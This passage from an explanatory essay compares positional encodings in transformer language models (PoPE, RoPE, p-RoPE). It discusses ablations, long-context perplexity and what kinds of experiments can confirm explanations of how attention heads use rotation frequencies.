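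The version without $\delta_c$ also tests how much positional heads matter. All its waves peak at distance zero, so if a token occurs twice in a row, a first-layer head must give the current copy a higher logit than the previous one, as with ALiBi. No first-layer head can therefore be a reliable previous-token head. Removing $\delta_c$ raises perplexity by only 0.09 for the smaller model and 0.02 for the larger one, so these models too must be able to work without such heads in the first layer.

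PoPE does better on long texts as well. After training on 1,024 tokens, its perplexity on books stayed largely stable up to 10,240 tokens, while RoPE's rose sharply. PoPE also did better than YaRN, a method that slows RoPE's rotation and trains the model further on longer texts. The general version of PoPE's code needs twice as much memory for the vectors it loads, though the researchers describe a way to avoid this.

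Gopalakrishnan and colleagues interpret the large norms of PoPE models in the fast frequencies as wider use of the frequency range. But these norms aren't directly comparable with those of RoPE models. A RoPE pair contributes nothing when its inputs are zero, whereas a PoPE coordinate becomes small only when its inputs are strongly negative, because $\mu(0)$ is about 0.69.

### How far does a better design confirm the explanation?

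When developers adopted larger bases, the stated reason was that a larger base makes attention decay more slowly with distance. Barbero and colleagues, who recount this history, later proposed that a larger base instead keeps content matches aligned over longer distances. Both explanations predict that a larger base helps on long texts, so the success of Llama 3 isn't evidence for one over the other.

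To support one explanation over another, an experiment has to change something on which they differ. Stopping the rotation of either the slow or the fast quarter of the pairs nearly does this, because a general benefit from having fewer rotations would appear in both cases. The research on attention sinks did this more fully by comparing a gate that can close with one that can't, and measuring the attention to the first token as well as the loss.

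The equivalent test for $p$-RoPE would be to look inside models trained with and without it. If the explanation is right, content heads should put most of their norm in the still pairs and should keep finding their targets at distances far beyond the training length. Rotating those pairs after training should then impair the content heads at long range but not the previous-token heads. Barbero and colleagues compared perplexity instead, and Karypis and colleagues also compared how often their models retrieve the right fact from a text. These scores don't show which pairs a head uses. The learned frequencies are better evidence about the slow pairs, because training moved most of them towards zero when they were allowed to change.

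A failed prediction about design is also hard to interpret. Gemma 7B's previous-token head relies on fast pairs, but a model trained without them can learn to do the same job differently. That model's nearly unchanged perplexity therefore doesn't refute the account of Gemma 7B, but it does mean that when a trained head depends on a component, designers can't infer how much worse a new model would do without it.
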